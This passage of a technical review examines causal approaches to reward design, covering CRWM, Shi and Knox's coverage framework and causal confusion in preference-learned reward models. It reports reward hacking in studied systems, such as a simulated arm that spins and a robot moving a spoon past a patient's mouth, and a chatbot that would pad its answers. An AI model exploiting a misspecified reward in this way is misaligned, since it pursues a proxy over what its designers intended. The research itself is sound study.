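| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.188 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.420 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.463 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.382 |

A larger weight on grasp force more than doubles the score (third and fourth rows). In the last three rows, increasing the weight on position first raises the score and then lowers it, so a single arrow with a single strength can't describe its effect. The reported number of training runs implies one run per set of weights, so small differences, such as 0.207 against 0.188, could be due to chance.

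These are interventions on the weights in the reward function, not on the physical variables. Setting the weight on vibration changes what the gripper learns to do, whereas do(V = 1) makes it shake. A vibration bonus added to the reward for success spoils the gripper's behaviour only if its weight exceeds 2, so an experiment that varied the weight only between 0 and 1 would miss the harm. Such experiments are useful to a designer, who wants to know what happens when a term is added to the reward, but they don't show whether vibration causes lifting. CRWM uses one node for both the weight and the variable.

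To turn the scores into a graph, Yang and colleagues use LimiX, a neural network pretrained on tables generated by random causal models. *LimiX* (2025) presents the network as a tool for classification, regression, filling in missing values and generating data. Yang and colleagues report that the network outputs a matrix of causal effects between all pairs of variables, but they don't explain how they get this matrix from a model that predicts table entries. Within one task, predicting the score from the weights would be enough to find the arrows from weights to score, because the weights are random. For the same reason, the weights have no effects on one another.

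Pooling the tasks could undo this advantage. Suppose an easy task with a success rate of 0.9 has a vibration term and a hard task with a success rate of 0.2 doesn't. In a combined table, vibration would seem to raise success by 0.7 even if its weight made no difference in either task. The task would be a hidden confounder unless the analysis accounted for which task each row came from, and Yang and colleagues don't describe doing this.

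### Refinement on step-level data

The training runs also produce a second dataset, which records the physical variables at every step. To combine tasks, the researchers replace task-specific names with shared ones. The positions of the scissors, the pot and the bottle all become "object position", and the researchers set variables that a task doesn't use to zero. This assumes that a variable plays the same causal role in every task, but an object's speed helps in throwing and can ruin stacking.

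The refinement adjusts a matrix M, in which Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the arrow from variable j to variable i. With sₜ for the list of variables at step t, it minimises

E‖sₜ − A(sₜ₋₁)sₜ₋₁‖² + λh(M) + c‖C ⊙ (M − M₀)‖²

where

A(s) = M ⊙ (1 + T(s))

h(M) = −log det(I − M ⊙ M)

The first term is the error in predicting each step from the previous one. T is a neural network that changes the strength of the arrows with the state, since a ball affects a hand only while they touch. The second term is the DAGMA constraint, which rules out cycles. The third pulls M towards the first graph M₀, most strongly for the arrows with the largest estimated effects. Each entry of C is the absolute value of an effect divided by the largest absolute value, and c is 1. Yang and colleagues keep M as the final graph and discard T. In a catching task, the refinement removed a false node for the ball's speed and added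 a missing link for the penalty on impacts.

The formulas have a problem with variables that persist over time. The best predictor of an object's position is usually its position one step earlier, but an arrow from a variable to itself is a cycle, so the constraint forces its entry in M to zero. Yang and colleagues say that the state-dependent part handles inertia and feedback. It can't do so directly, because T only multiplies the entries of M, which leaves this entry at zero.

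The gripper shows what can go wrong. Suppose it takes several readings during each attempt. The grip stays the same throughout, while each reading of vibration matches the grip with probability 0.8 and each reading of lift with probability 0.9. If all three variables are coded as +1 or −1, the lowest possible prediction errors, added over the three variables, are:

| Graph | Self-arrows allowed, fixed strengths | No self-arrows, fixed strengths | No self-arrows, strengths vary with the state |
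|---|---|---|---|
| V ← G → L (true) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| V → G → L (false) | 1.23 | 2.00 | 1.36 |

When self-arrows are allowed, the time order of the data favours the true graph. Without them, nothing in the true graph can predict the grip, and the two graphs fit equally well. If the strengths of the arrows depend on the state, the false graph fits better, because T receives the whole previous state, including the grip, and can adjust the arrow from vibration to grip until the prediction exactly equals the previous grip. Vibration then has a causal path to success in the false graph. The pull towards the first graph might prevent this, but only if the first graph is correct.

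The strengths in M are similarly ambiguous. Halving an entry of M and doubling the corresponding factor 1 + T gives the same prediction, so the data barely determine the strength of arrows with low confidence in the first graph. The next stage of CRWM still selects arrows by strength.

Yang and colleagues support the state-dependent part with a theorem that a fixed graph predicts worse whenever the true strengths vary. The theorem assumes that this variation depends on the state, averages zero and is statistically independent of the state. If the state fully determines the variation, these conditions make it zero everywhere. If the variation has another source of randomness, a network that sees only the state can't predict it. The theorem therefore doesn't support using a network like T.

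They also expect combining many tasks to remove errors specific to one task. This should help with accidents of naming, but not with a spurious correlate that has the same cause in every task. For example, if motors always vibrate under load, vibration will accompany a firm grip in every task.

The step-level data also can't correct the arrows into the score, which matter most for pruning. The score describes a finished policy, and the published description of the step-level data includes only physical variables. The arrows into the score must therefore come from the first graph, and the refinement can change only the arrows upstream of them.

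### From arrows to reward code

CRWM next divides the absolute strengths in M into a weak and a strong group with 2-means clustering, which makes the values within each group as similar as possible. The cut-off is halfway between the two group averages, and CRWM removes the arrows below it. For strengths of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.7 and 0.9, the averages are 0.1 and 0.8, so the cut-off is 0.45 and two arrows remain. If the strongest arrow had a strength of 5 instead of 0.9, the cut-off would rise to about 2.6 and CRWM would also remove the arrow of strength 0.7. Because the clustering always produces a strong group, CRWM keeps some arrows even if all of them are noise.

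The language model receives the surviving arrows as a list of sources, targets and strengths, along with the task description and the available observations. The prompt instructs it to use only terms with a causal path to the score and to give all others a coefficient of zero. With the correct gripper graph, this rule would allow grip and lift but exclude vibration. The prompt also instructs the model to choose the allowed terms that suit the task and to use the strengths as a guide to their weights. The language model does the pruning itself, and Yang and colleagues mention no separate check that the code matches the graph.

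### Results on six held-out tasks

Yang and colleagues built the graph from 14 tasks with the two simulated hands and tested it on six others. A version of DeepSeek-V3 wrote the rewards for every method. CRWM's mean success rate was 0.85. It reached 0.92 on catching two objects, 0.88 on pouring from a kettle and 0.87 on lifting the pot, but only 0.65 on passing an object between hands placed side by side. On catching two objects and lifting the pot, it did better than Eureka, which needed four rounds of revision, and about as well as URDP, which needed between one and four. Without a graph or revisions, the language model's rewards had success rates near zero on the pot and the kettle.

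The researchers also removed or replaced parts of CRWM:

| Version | Mean success rate |
|---|---|
| Full CRWM | 0.85 |
| No first graph, only step-level data | 0.36 |
| No state-dependent strengths | 0.35 |
| First graph imposed as a rigid mask | 0.38 |
| Graph guessed by the language model | 0.09 |

Each data source alone gave less than half the success rate of the combination. Replacing LimiX with AVICI, another pretrained model for causal discovery, barely changed the results, so the success doesn't seem to depend on LimiX specifically. Removing the constraint against cycles lowered the success rate by 0.04 to 0.10 on the three tasks for which the paper prints numbers. Removing it also permits self-arrows, so the ban on them probably did less harm in these tasks than it could in the gripper example.

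The result of 0.09 shows how much harm a bad graph can do when the prompt requires the language model to follow it. If the graph lacks a path from a useful term to the score, the model has to drop that term. The result is weaker evidence of how well a language model can choose terms on its own. LaRe's factors also came from a language model, and they worked well on other tasks.

The ablations don't show whether the benefit comes from causal structure. CRWM's prompt includes information from thousands of training runs about which terms go with high scores, and how strongly. A separate simple regression of the score on the weights for each task could provide a similar list without a causal graph. If a prompt with that list also reached 0.85, the benefit would come from the training runs and not the graph. Yang and colleagues don't report this comparison.

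### Sixteen candidates and 4,200 training runs

CRWM generates 16 reward functions for each new task. Yang and colleagues call the method zero-shot because it has no "evolutionary search iterations", meaning rounds of revising the first batch using test results. But they don't say whether the reported success rate is for the best candidate, the average of all 16, or one chosen in advance.

This affects how impressive the result is. If each candidate had a 10 per cent chance of working, a batch of 16 would contain at least one success 81 per cent of the time. Finding it would require training 16 policies and comparing their scores, as Eureka does in its first round. CRWM would then avoid the later rounds but would still need feedback from the task. The comparison with the unguided language model would still be fair if the same rule applied to both.

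The count of iterations also leaves out the computation needed to build the graph, which the paper reports separately. The 14 training tasks yielded about 140 reward functions, each trained with 30 sets of weights. This made 4,200 training runs, which took roughly 50 hours on eight A800 processors. A round of revision takes about one hour on the same hardware. Four rounds of Eureka on each of the six held-out tasks would take 24 hours, so CRWM used about twice as much computation before it wrote its first reward for them. It would break even with Eureka after 12 or 13 tasks, and later with URDP, which needs fewer rounds. The 4,200 runs also don't include any training that Eureka and URDP did to produce the 140 reward functions.

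The initial effort could be worthwhile for a laboratory with dozens of similar tasks. But CRWM can use only the variables in its shared list. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a task involving fluids or soft objects might need new variables and more training data.

### Other simulators and a real robot

To test transfer, Yang and colleagues built a graph from all 20 two-handed tasks and applied it to ManiSkill2, a benchmark with single robot arms and a different physics engine. CRWM succeeded in 64 per cent of attempts at picking up a cube, 89 per cent at opening a cabinet and 80 per cent at turning a tap. Eureka needed up to six rounds of revision to get similar results. The researchers chose three tasks whose relevant variables were already on the shared list, so the test shows that the graph can carry over to a new robot when the variables stay the same.

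The real-robot test trained no policy. Human operators steered a robot through 25 successful and 25 failed attempts at each of three tasks: picking up a cube, lifting a pot and opening scissors. The researchers then checked how often a reward function gave a successful attempt a higher average reward than a failed one, over all 625 pairs per task:

| Reward function | Cube | Pot | Scissors | Average |
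|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 62.5% | 47.9% | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| With CRWM's graph | 99.6% | 95.3% | 94.5% | 96.5% |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so CRWM's rewards clearly distinguish success from failure in these recordings. However, a spurious correlate can also score well on this test. In the gripper's log, the hand vibrates in 74 per cent of successes and 26 per cent of failures. A reward for vibration alone would rank 74 per cent of pairs correctly, counting ties as half, yet a robot trained on it would learn to vibrate its hand. A reward for open scissors might also separate successful attempts from failures in which the scissors stayed shut. Reward hacking appears only when an agent tries to maximise the reward, so it would not appear in these recordings, where the operators were trying to do the task.

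Yang and colleagues promise to release their code after review, but no public code or independent replication was known as of early October 2026. Researchers are also pursuing other approaches, including evolutionary search in *R²E* (2026) and the reuse of reward modules in *MLREF* (2026).

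## Choosing which outcomes to reward from a causal graph

CRWM uses its graph to prune terms that a language model might otherwise write. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) starts with what people want from a task and is for designers without expertise in reinforcement learning. The designer lists measurable outcomes from a description of the task, uses a causal graph to select a subset for the reward that requires few resources, and sets the weights by asking someone to compare pairs of imagined results. The framework takes the graph as given. Shi and Knox suggest that experts could supply it or that the work is "possibly even automated", but they name no discovery algorithm.

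### From objectives to measurements

To find the objectives, the designer lists everything the task should achieve and asks why each item matters, a procedure inspired by the decision analyst Ralph Keeney. For a self-driving car, avoiding traffic and avoiding roadworks both matter because they save time, while driving smoothly matters because it keeps passengers comfortable. Each objective then needs at least one measurable outcome variable. Shi and Knox suggest trip duration for time, peak acceleration for collisions and a satisfaction rating for comfort.

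The items in lists like this tend to overlap. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs, which counts damage to the car twice. Both terms are needed, because collisions also hurt people and repair costs also reflect wear, so Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the terms into parts that don't overlap. Shi and Knox instead leave out whole variables whose causes are already in the reward. They reason that a downstream variable reflects the effects of the variables upstream of it, so measuring the upstream variables can take its place.

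### Coverage and the cheapest cut

The designer gives every variable a weight, which might reflect how hard it is to measure, and marks the variables that the reward has to account for. A variable is covered if it is selected, or if it has parents and all of them are covered. The task is to select the set of variables with the lowest total weight that covers all the marked variables.

In an invented driving example, following distance (F) and speed (S) influence hard braking (B), which influences the passengers' discomfort (D). Speed also influences trip time (T). F, S and T each take 1 unit of effort to measure, B takes 2, and D takes 10 because someone has to ask the passengers. The designer marks D and T as the outcomes that matter.

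| Selected variables | Cost | Why D and T are covered |
|---|---|---|
| F and S | 2 | F and S cover B, B covers D, and S covers T |
| B and T | 3 | B covers D, and T is selected |
| D and T | 11 | Both are selected |

The optimal cover consists of following distance (F) and speed (S), so the reward is a weighted sum of the two. The reward includes neither discomfort nor trip time, the only two outcomes the designer wanted to account for.

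Each additional variable doubles the number of subsets, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. Shi and Knox avoid this by proving that a selection covers the marked variables exactly when every path to them from a variable without parents contains a selected variable. If a path contained none, its first variable would be uncovered, so the next would be too, and so on down to the marked variable at the end.

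Finding the lowest-cost way to block all paths is a minimum-cut problem, which works like a network of pipes. Each variable is a pipe whose capacity equals the variable's cost, and each arrow is a connection of unlimited capacity. Water enters at the variables without parents and drains at the marked ones. Ford and Fulkerson proved in 1956 that the largest possible flow equals the capacity of the minimum cut, and standard algorithms find both in polynomial time. In the driving example, one unit can flow through F and one through S, so every cover costs at least 2.

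The method does not favor variables because people care about them. In the driving example, the reward would include discomfort only if its cost were below 1, which would mean it had a lower measurement cost than following distance. Shi and Knox allow the cost to include quality, so a designer could assign higher costs to poor substitutes. But each variable has only one cost, which cannot reflect that speed may be a good substitute for trip time and a poor one for discomfort.

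The variables without parents always form a valid cover, because every path starts at one of them. If the graph went back to the pedals and steering wheel, the smallest set of variables to reward might mostly describe how the car moves its own controls.

### What speed and following distance leave out

Suppose the road surface also affects discomfort but is missing from the graph. Two trips with the same speed and following distance then get the same reward, even if one is on smooth asphalt and the other on cobblestones. If the car's route is fixed and cobblestones are equally unpleasant at any speed, the omission changes every policy's reward by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If the car chooses its route, it has no reason to avoid cobblestones. If cobblestones are worse at high speed, it has no extra reason to slow down on them.

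Adding the road surface to the graph at a cost of 1 would lead the method to select it along with F and S, but the reward would still leave out any other cause that nobody thought to include. A passenger's discomfort rating would include the effects of cobbles, worn shock absorbers and anything else that causes discomfort, whether or not it is in the graph.

A complete graph still wouldn't guarantee a good reward, because coverage ignores the shape of the relationships. Suppose the trip is 100 kilometres long, following distance is fixed, the number of hard brakings grows with the square of speed, and passengers would accept ten more minutes of travel to avoid one hard braking:

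| Speed | Trip time | Hard brakings | Time plus 10 minutes per braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 120 min | 1 | 130 min |
| 100 km/h | 60 min | 4 | 100 min |
| 150 km/h | 40 min | 9 | 130 min |

Passengers want the car to drive at 100 km/h, but a reward with a single weight on speed can't express this. A positive weight makes 150 score higher than 100, a negative weight makes 50 score higher, and a weight of zero makes all speeds score the same. The more expensive cover, braking (B) and trip time (T), can express the preference with one weight on each outcome. Shi and Knox assume a linear reward but note that its terms can capture non-linear relationships, so the designer could instead use the square and the reciprocal of speed as terms. The designer would then need to know how speed affects braking and trip time, which isn't necessary when both are measured directly.

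### Rewarding causes and rewarding outcomes

Knox and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the framework, endorse Sutton and Barto's advice to reward what an agent achieves, not how it does so. In a review of 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, they found 13 whose rewards encouraged particular ways of driving. One of these rewarded keeping a greater distance from other vehicles, much like the term for F in the cheapest cover. Another rewarded staying near the centre of the track, which its designers reported kept the car from taking the best line. Knox and colleagues explain that when an agent trades some of one desired outcome for another, the overall result improves if the weights are right, but when it gives up a desired outcome for more following distance, the overall result can get worse.

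Shi and Knox cite this work and criticise reward shaping for building in people's ideas of how to do a task. They also claim that their framework reduces reward hacking because its terms come from objectives and not from "shaped intermediate behaviors". The claim holds for the list of objectives, but the selection step can replace an outcome with an intermediate behaviour. In their simplified procedure, for cases where some costs or arrows are unknown, they describe extra terms from higher in the graph as reward shaping, but the main algorithm can select the same variables for the reward itself.

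An experiment by Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, shows how rewarding a genuine cause of the desired outcome can produce the wrong behaviour. They asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to write a reward for an agent in a small grid. The agent had to be fed for as many steps as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Every available algorithm could learn from a reward for being fed alone. Even so, 97 per cent of the participants added other terms, and 53 per cent submitted rewards that failed to encode the task in at least some layouts of the grid. One participant gave the agent 0.3 for each step in which it was hungry but not thirsty, and the optimal policy was to stay at the water and drink forever.

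Quenching thirst helps the agent to eat, so unlike the gripper's vibration, it isn't a spurious correlate. Under the coverage rule, it can't be a substitute on its own, because eating also requires being at the food and choosing to eat. A weighted sum of all three causes can also be exploited, because a thirsty agent that stands at the food and keeps trying to eat would collect two of the three rewards without eating.

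An upstream substitute is safe under stricter conditions than coverage. Let Y be the outcome, w its weight and X the selected variables, and suppose that

Y = f(X) + noise

where the noise has the same average under every policy. The expected values of w·Y and w·f(X) then differ by the same constant for every policy, so both rewards rank the policies identically. The choice of route breaks this condition, because it changes the average of the noise. New brakes can break it by changing f after training. Replacing f with a weighted sum can break it even if nothing else changes.

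The condition holds in the gripper example because the robot can affect the lift only through its grip. Rewarding a firm grip therefore produces the same behaviour as rewarding the lift. If the robot also had to decide whether to raise its arm, a reward for grip alone would leave it holding the object on the table.

When designers can't observe an outcome during training, Shi and Knox recommend rewarding an upstream substitute. Decision analysts call such a substitute a proxy attribute, which *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) defines as an indirect measure of an ultimate objective. Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, want attributes to be direct, but also unambiguous, comprehensive, operational and understandable. Speed is easier to measure than discomfort, so designers may reasonably accept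 a less direct measure. When they can observe the outcome, they can keep it in the reward and put speed and following distance into a shaping potential, which can't change the optimal policies. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward and the shaping terms separately and reporting the return for each.

### Setting the weights

Once the designer has selected the terms, Shi and Knox find the weights by asking someone to choose between pairs of imagined trips. If the reward includes B and T, a question might be whether avoiding one hard braking is worth ten more minutes of travel. Let q be the first trip's values on the selected variables minus the second's. Preferring the first trip means that the weights w satisfy w · q ≥ 0, which rules out all the weights on one side of a plane. The method then constructs the next pair so that the new plane passes through the centre of the remaining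 weights.

Only the ratio of the weights matters, so a single angle between 0 and 90 degrees can represent two non-negative weights. If each answer halves the range, seven answers narrow it to about 0.7 degrees. For n terms, Shi and Knox give a bound of O(n log κ) questions, where κ = nR/ε, R is the size of the initial region and ε is the permitted error. For fixed R and ε, this bound grows slightly faster than the number of terms.

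The bound assumes that the person answers every question correctly. Each plane passes through the middle of the remaining region, so some weights remain whichever answer the person gives, and the answers can never conflict. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but it also means that a wrong answer goes undetected. Suppose the true angle is 10 degrees and the person wrongly answers the first question by saying that it is above 45. Even if all later answers are correct, the method will settle at 45 degrees.

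Questions about upstream variables are also harder to answer. To choose between two combinations of speed and following distance, a passenger has to predict how long and how uncomfortable each trip would be. In the simulations in *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models*, a decision maker generally made smaller errors when first predicting the effects on the objectives and then weighing the objectives than when weighing the attributes directly. By default, Shi and Knox's method also restricts weights to non-negative values, which assumes that more of each variable is better. Nobody can say in advance whether more speed is better, so the designer would have to allow negative weights as well.

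Shi and Knox prove that the selection algorithm works and take the bound on the number of questions from earlier research, but they report no experiments. The nearest evidence comes from *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026), which also fits weights to preferences between imagined results but takes its reward terms from a language model, without a causal graph. In a simulated insulin task, a language model stated the preferences based on a realistic description of the objectives. The fitted reward had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the true one, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward directly from the same description. On one of two traffic rewards, the fitted version did worse. No human stated any preferences in these tests, and the paper leaves open whether people can sensibly judge imagined results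 that could never happen.

### One wrong arrow

If a discovery algorithm supplied the graph, its mistakes would change the list of rewarded outcomes. Suppose the designer of the driving reward also marks tolls, M, which cost 3 to record and have no parents in the correct graph. The cheapest selection then depends on the errors in the graph:

| Graph | Cheapest selection | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | F, S and M | 5 |
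| False arrow S → M | F and S | 2 |
| Missing arrow F → B | S and M | 4 |
| Missing arrow S → T | B, T and M, or F, S, T and M | 6 |

The false arrow removes tolls from the reward, so the car can take toll roads without penalty. An algorithm might well draw this arrow, because toll motorways are faster and a log that doesn't record the type of road would show speed and tolls rising together. The missing arrow into braking removes following distance, which leaves speed as the only driving term. Only the last error is harmless in this respect, because trip time loses its only parent and the method has to select it. Both harmful errors also lower the cost, so the output looks like a better solution. A false arrow can delete something that people want here, whereas under CRWM's rule of dropping terms with no path to success, it tends to keep a useless term.

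The direction of an arrow can matter just as much. Shi and Knox note that trip time and collisions influence each other, which would create a cycle. They break it by keeping only the arrow from the variable that can be measured first, which they take to be trip time. If collisions had no other parent in the graph, selecting trip time would cover them, and the reward would favour short trips without including a term for collisions.

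The preference questions wouldn't reveal the omission, because the imagined trips differ only in the selected variables, which don't include tolls or crashes. A designer could instead show people complete trips and check whether the reward ranks the trips as they do. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that ends in a crash halfway with a car that stays parked, and found that seven of the nine published rewards they could evaluate scored the crash higher. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses this kind of comparison to measure how well a reward matches a person's preferences.

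The check works only if people can see the missing outcome. In one task in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a simulated robot scratches a patient's itch. A policy trained on an automatically designed reward achieved at least 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, but it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. The benchmark's reward evidently gave contact force too little weight or none. Two of the researchers also rated videos of the policies, but contact force is hard to judge from a video.

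## Causal confusion in rewards learned from human preferences

Shi and Knox use people's comparisons only to set the weights on terms that a designer has already chosen. A reward model is a network that learns the whole reward function from such comparisons by learning to predict which behaviour people prefer. Developers of language models rely on reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. But a comparison records which behaviour a person preferred but not why, so the network can fit the comparisons by rewarding something that merely accompanies what people want.

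### How a reward model fits comparisons

Each comparison shows a person two behaviours, A and B, which might be two runs of a robot or two answers to a question. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that each behaviour has a reward r and that

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(B) − r(A))

where σ is the sigmoid function. If B's reward is higher by 1, people prefer B 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88 per cent of the time. For a robot, r is the sum of the step rewards over the run. Training adjusts the network to minimise

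L_pref = −E[log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))]

A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the robot or the language model on r. For language models, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the initial model.

Suppose the reward model for a chatbot has the form r = a · accuracy + b · length, and in every recorded pair the preferred answer is one unit more accurate and one unit longer. The model then gives each recorded preference the probability σ(a + b), so the weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all fit equally well. The data can't distinguish a reward for accuracy from a reward for length. Testing the model on further pairs from the same source doesn't help, because the more accurate answer is also longer in those pairs. A chatbot trained with the weights (0, 2) would learn to pad its answers.

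The correlation between length and accuracy doesn't have to be perfect for the network to reward length. If the network can't detect accuracy, or can measure it only roughly, length improves its predictions and gets a positive weight, however many comparisons it is trained on. A reward model that couldn't detect whether the gripper had lifted the object would reward vibration for the same reason.

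### A robot arm that spins

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) is the first systematic study of this problem. It uses simulated tasks with known reward functions, so each learned reward can be compared with the true one. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on the patient's arm.

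No people took part. The researchers recorded a well-trained policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in, from none to 100 per cent, and used the true reward to decide which run in each pair was better. The largest dataset paired 324 runs in every possible way, which gave 52,326 comparisons. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, with three random seeds each:

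| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Policy trained on | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| | | true reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| | | true reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| | | true reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

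The reward models ranked new pairs of recorded runs almost perfectly, but the policies trained with these models performed badly. In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so the fault was in the reward and not in the reinforcement learning algorithm.

In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but in the recorded runs fast rotation was slightly more common in high-reward states, so the network gave it a small positive weight. This weight does little harm among the recorded runs because their speeds are similar. If each unit of speed adds 0.1 to the reward, a difference of one unit has little effect, but an arm that learns to spin 100 units faster gains 10, which can outweigh the rest of the reward.

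The failure in Feeding had a different cause. Most recorded runs brought the spoon towards the patient from the front, so moving it further in that direction usually brought it closer to the mouth. The network learned to reward the signed difference between the spoon's and mouth's positions instead of the distance between them, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The spoon's position relative to the mouth is a true causal parent of the reward, so a correct causal graph would not have prevented the network from learning the wrong function of it.

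More comparisons helped in some tasks. As the dataset grew from 780 pairs to 7,140 and then 52,326, the success rate in Feeding rose from 6 to 44 and then 60 per cent, but in Itch Scratching it never exceeded 2 per cent. In Reacher, the largest dataset gave the highest test accuracy and by far the lowest true reward. HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, was an exception, as its learned reward correctly favoured the better policy with the largest dataset. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

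### Distractors, noisy labels and missing information

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time. In Reacher, the reward model's inputs included several distractors, variables such as joint angles and angular velocities that have no influence on the true reward. Removing them all improved the policy drastically, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. In Feeding, removing distractors did not help, because the main error involved a genuine cause of the reward. The researchers knew which variables to remove because they had the formula for the true reward, which a designer who needs a reward model doesn't have.

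They also simulated imperfect raters. One rater chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, one gave less weight to earlier parts of a run, one skipped pairs in which both runs were poor, and one gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. Policies became much worse while test accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs led to worse policies than models with 98.5 per cent that had trained on less data, so the most accurate reward model is not always the best one to choose.

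To see why, the researchers used EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences that don't affect the optimal policy. In Feeding, the random rater's reward model was closer to the true reward on the recorded runs than a model trained on perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). It was further from the true reward in the states that the trained policies visited (0.164 against 0.130). These gaps are small, but they suggest how a reward model can seem more accurate on the recorded data yet perform worse when used to train a policy.

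The experiment on missing information gave the clearest results. In Feeding, people care whether the food ends up in the mouth or on the floor. When the reward model's inputs included the food variables, the trained policy succeeded 97 per cent of the time. (The table's 60 per cent was for a reward model that also had full information, but apparently with a smaller network.) Without those variables, success fell to 4 per cent, and the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth while spilling the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without the food variables, so only the reward model needed them.

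The Itch Scratching task shows that having all the relevant variables may not be enough. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved far enough since its last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model had all the measurements needed to identify a scratch, but it failed even with more data, a larger network, no distractors and perfect labels. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added a variable that indicated whether a scratch had taken place, but this meant that a person had done the hardest part of the causal modelling.

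Tien and colleagues also tried to keep the agent near the recorded states by penalizing it for leaving them, using another trained network to compute the penalty. Performance got even worse because the agent could exploit errors in both networks.

### A glass of still water

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks to isolate the problem. They call the learning offline because the recorded runs are fixed in advance. In three of the tasks, an agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water. The water ripples as the agent walks and becomes still when it stops. If the recorded agents walk straight to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success, but an agent trained to keep the water still can stop anywhere. In the other three tasks, the goal is usually in one place during training, or the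 key the agent must fetch is usually yellow, and this changes in testing.

The proposed remedy, IMPEC, ranks the recorded runs from best to worst. It places each new run by asking a person to compare it with runs already in the ranking. With binary search, sorting 32 runs takes at most 129 questions, and the finished ranking supplies labels for all 496 pairs. To choose which run to add next, IMPEC keeps a probability distribution over the reward network's weights and picks the run whose place in the ranking should most reduce the uncertainty about them. If "reach the goal" and "keep the water still" both remain plausible as the reward, a run that stops in the wrong place is very informative.

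| Task | Misleading cue | Standard preference learning | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | still water | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 |
| Moving obstacles | still water | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 11.8 ± 2.8 |
| Lava | still water | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 |
| Lava, changing goal | position of the goal | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 |
| Fetch a key | colour of the key | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 |
| Go to a door | position of the door | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 |

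The figures are true returns over five seeds. The large spreads for the standard method come from runs in which the reward model learned to rely on the misleading cue, which IMPEC avoided more often. Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. They also warn that IMPEC may be sensitive to wrong answers. One wrong answer can put a run in the wrong place in the ranking, which then produces wrong labels for many pairs.

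IMPEC searches for recorded runs that separate the possible explanations. It doesn't discover a causal graph, and no one labels the spurious cue for it. If no recorded agent stopped away from the goal, no choice of questions could show that still water is worthless.

### When comparisons identify a cause

Whether length causes people to prefer an answer depends on what they would have preferred if the answer had been longer but otherwise the same. This is a question about an intervention, and researchers can answer it from recorded comparisons only under assumptions that they usually leave unstated in reward modelling.

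The data need enough variation. Unless they include both short accurate answers and long inaccurate ones, the weights on accuracy and length remain ambiguous, however many pairs there are. This is easy to check in a table with two columns. But almost every text is unique, so the variation has to be in attributes of the text, and someone has to know which attributes to check. Sampling two answers at random from the same chatbot doesn't guarantee this variation, because whatever makes the chatbot's better answers longer affects both samples.

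A rater's label must also depend only on the pair they are comparing. If raters become stricter after seeing a few excellent answers, they can label the same pair differently depending on what came before.

Finally, there must be no hidden confounder, and a user's own aims can easily be one. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are beginners who prefer long answers and half are experts who prefer short ones. Beginners phrase 90 per cent of their questions in plain words, and experts only 10 per cent. Among plainly worded questions, the long answer then wins 90 per cent of the time. But rewording an expert's question doesn't turn the expert into a beginner:

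P(long answer preferred | plain wording) = 0.9

P(long answer preferred | do(plain wording)) = 0.5

If novices word their questions plainly and prefer long answers, a reward model that is given the question but no information about the user learns to reward long answers to plainly worded questions. Its rewards become inaccurate when experts, who prefer shorter answers, start to write plainly too.

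Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes standard statistical corrections for such problems. One is to average the reward over the confounders:

r_causal(y) = Σ_z r(y, z) P(z)

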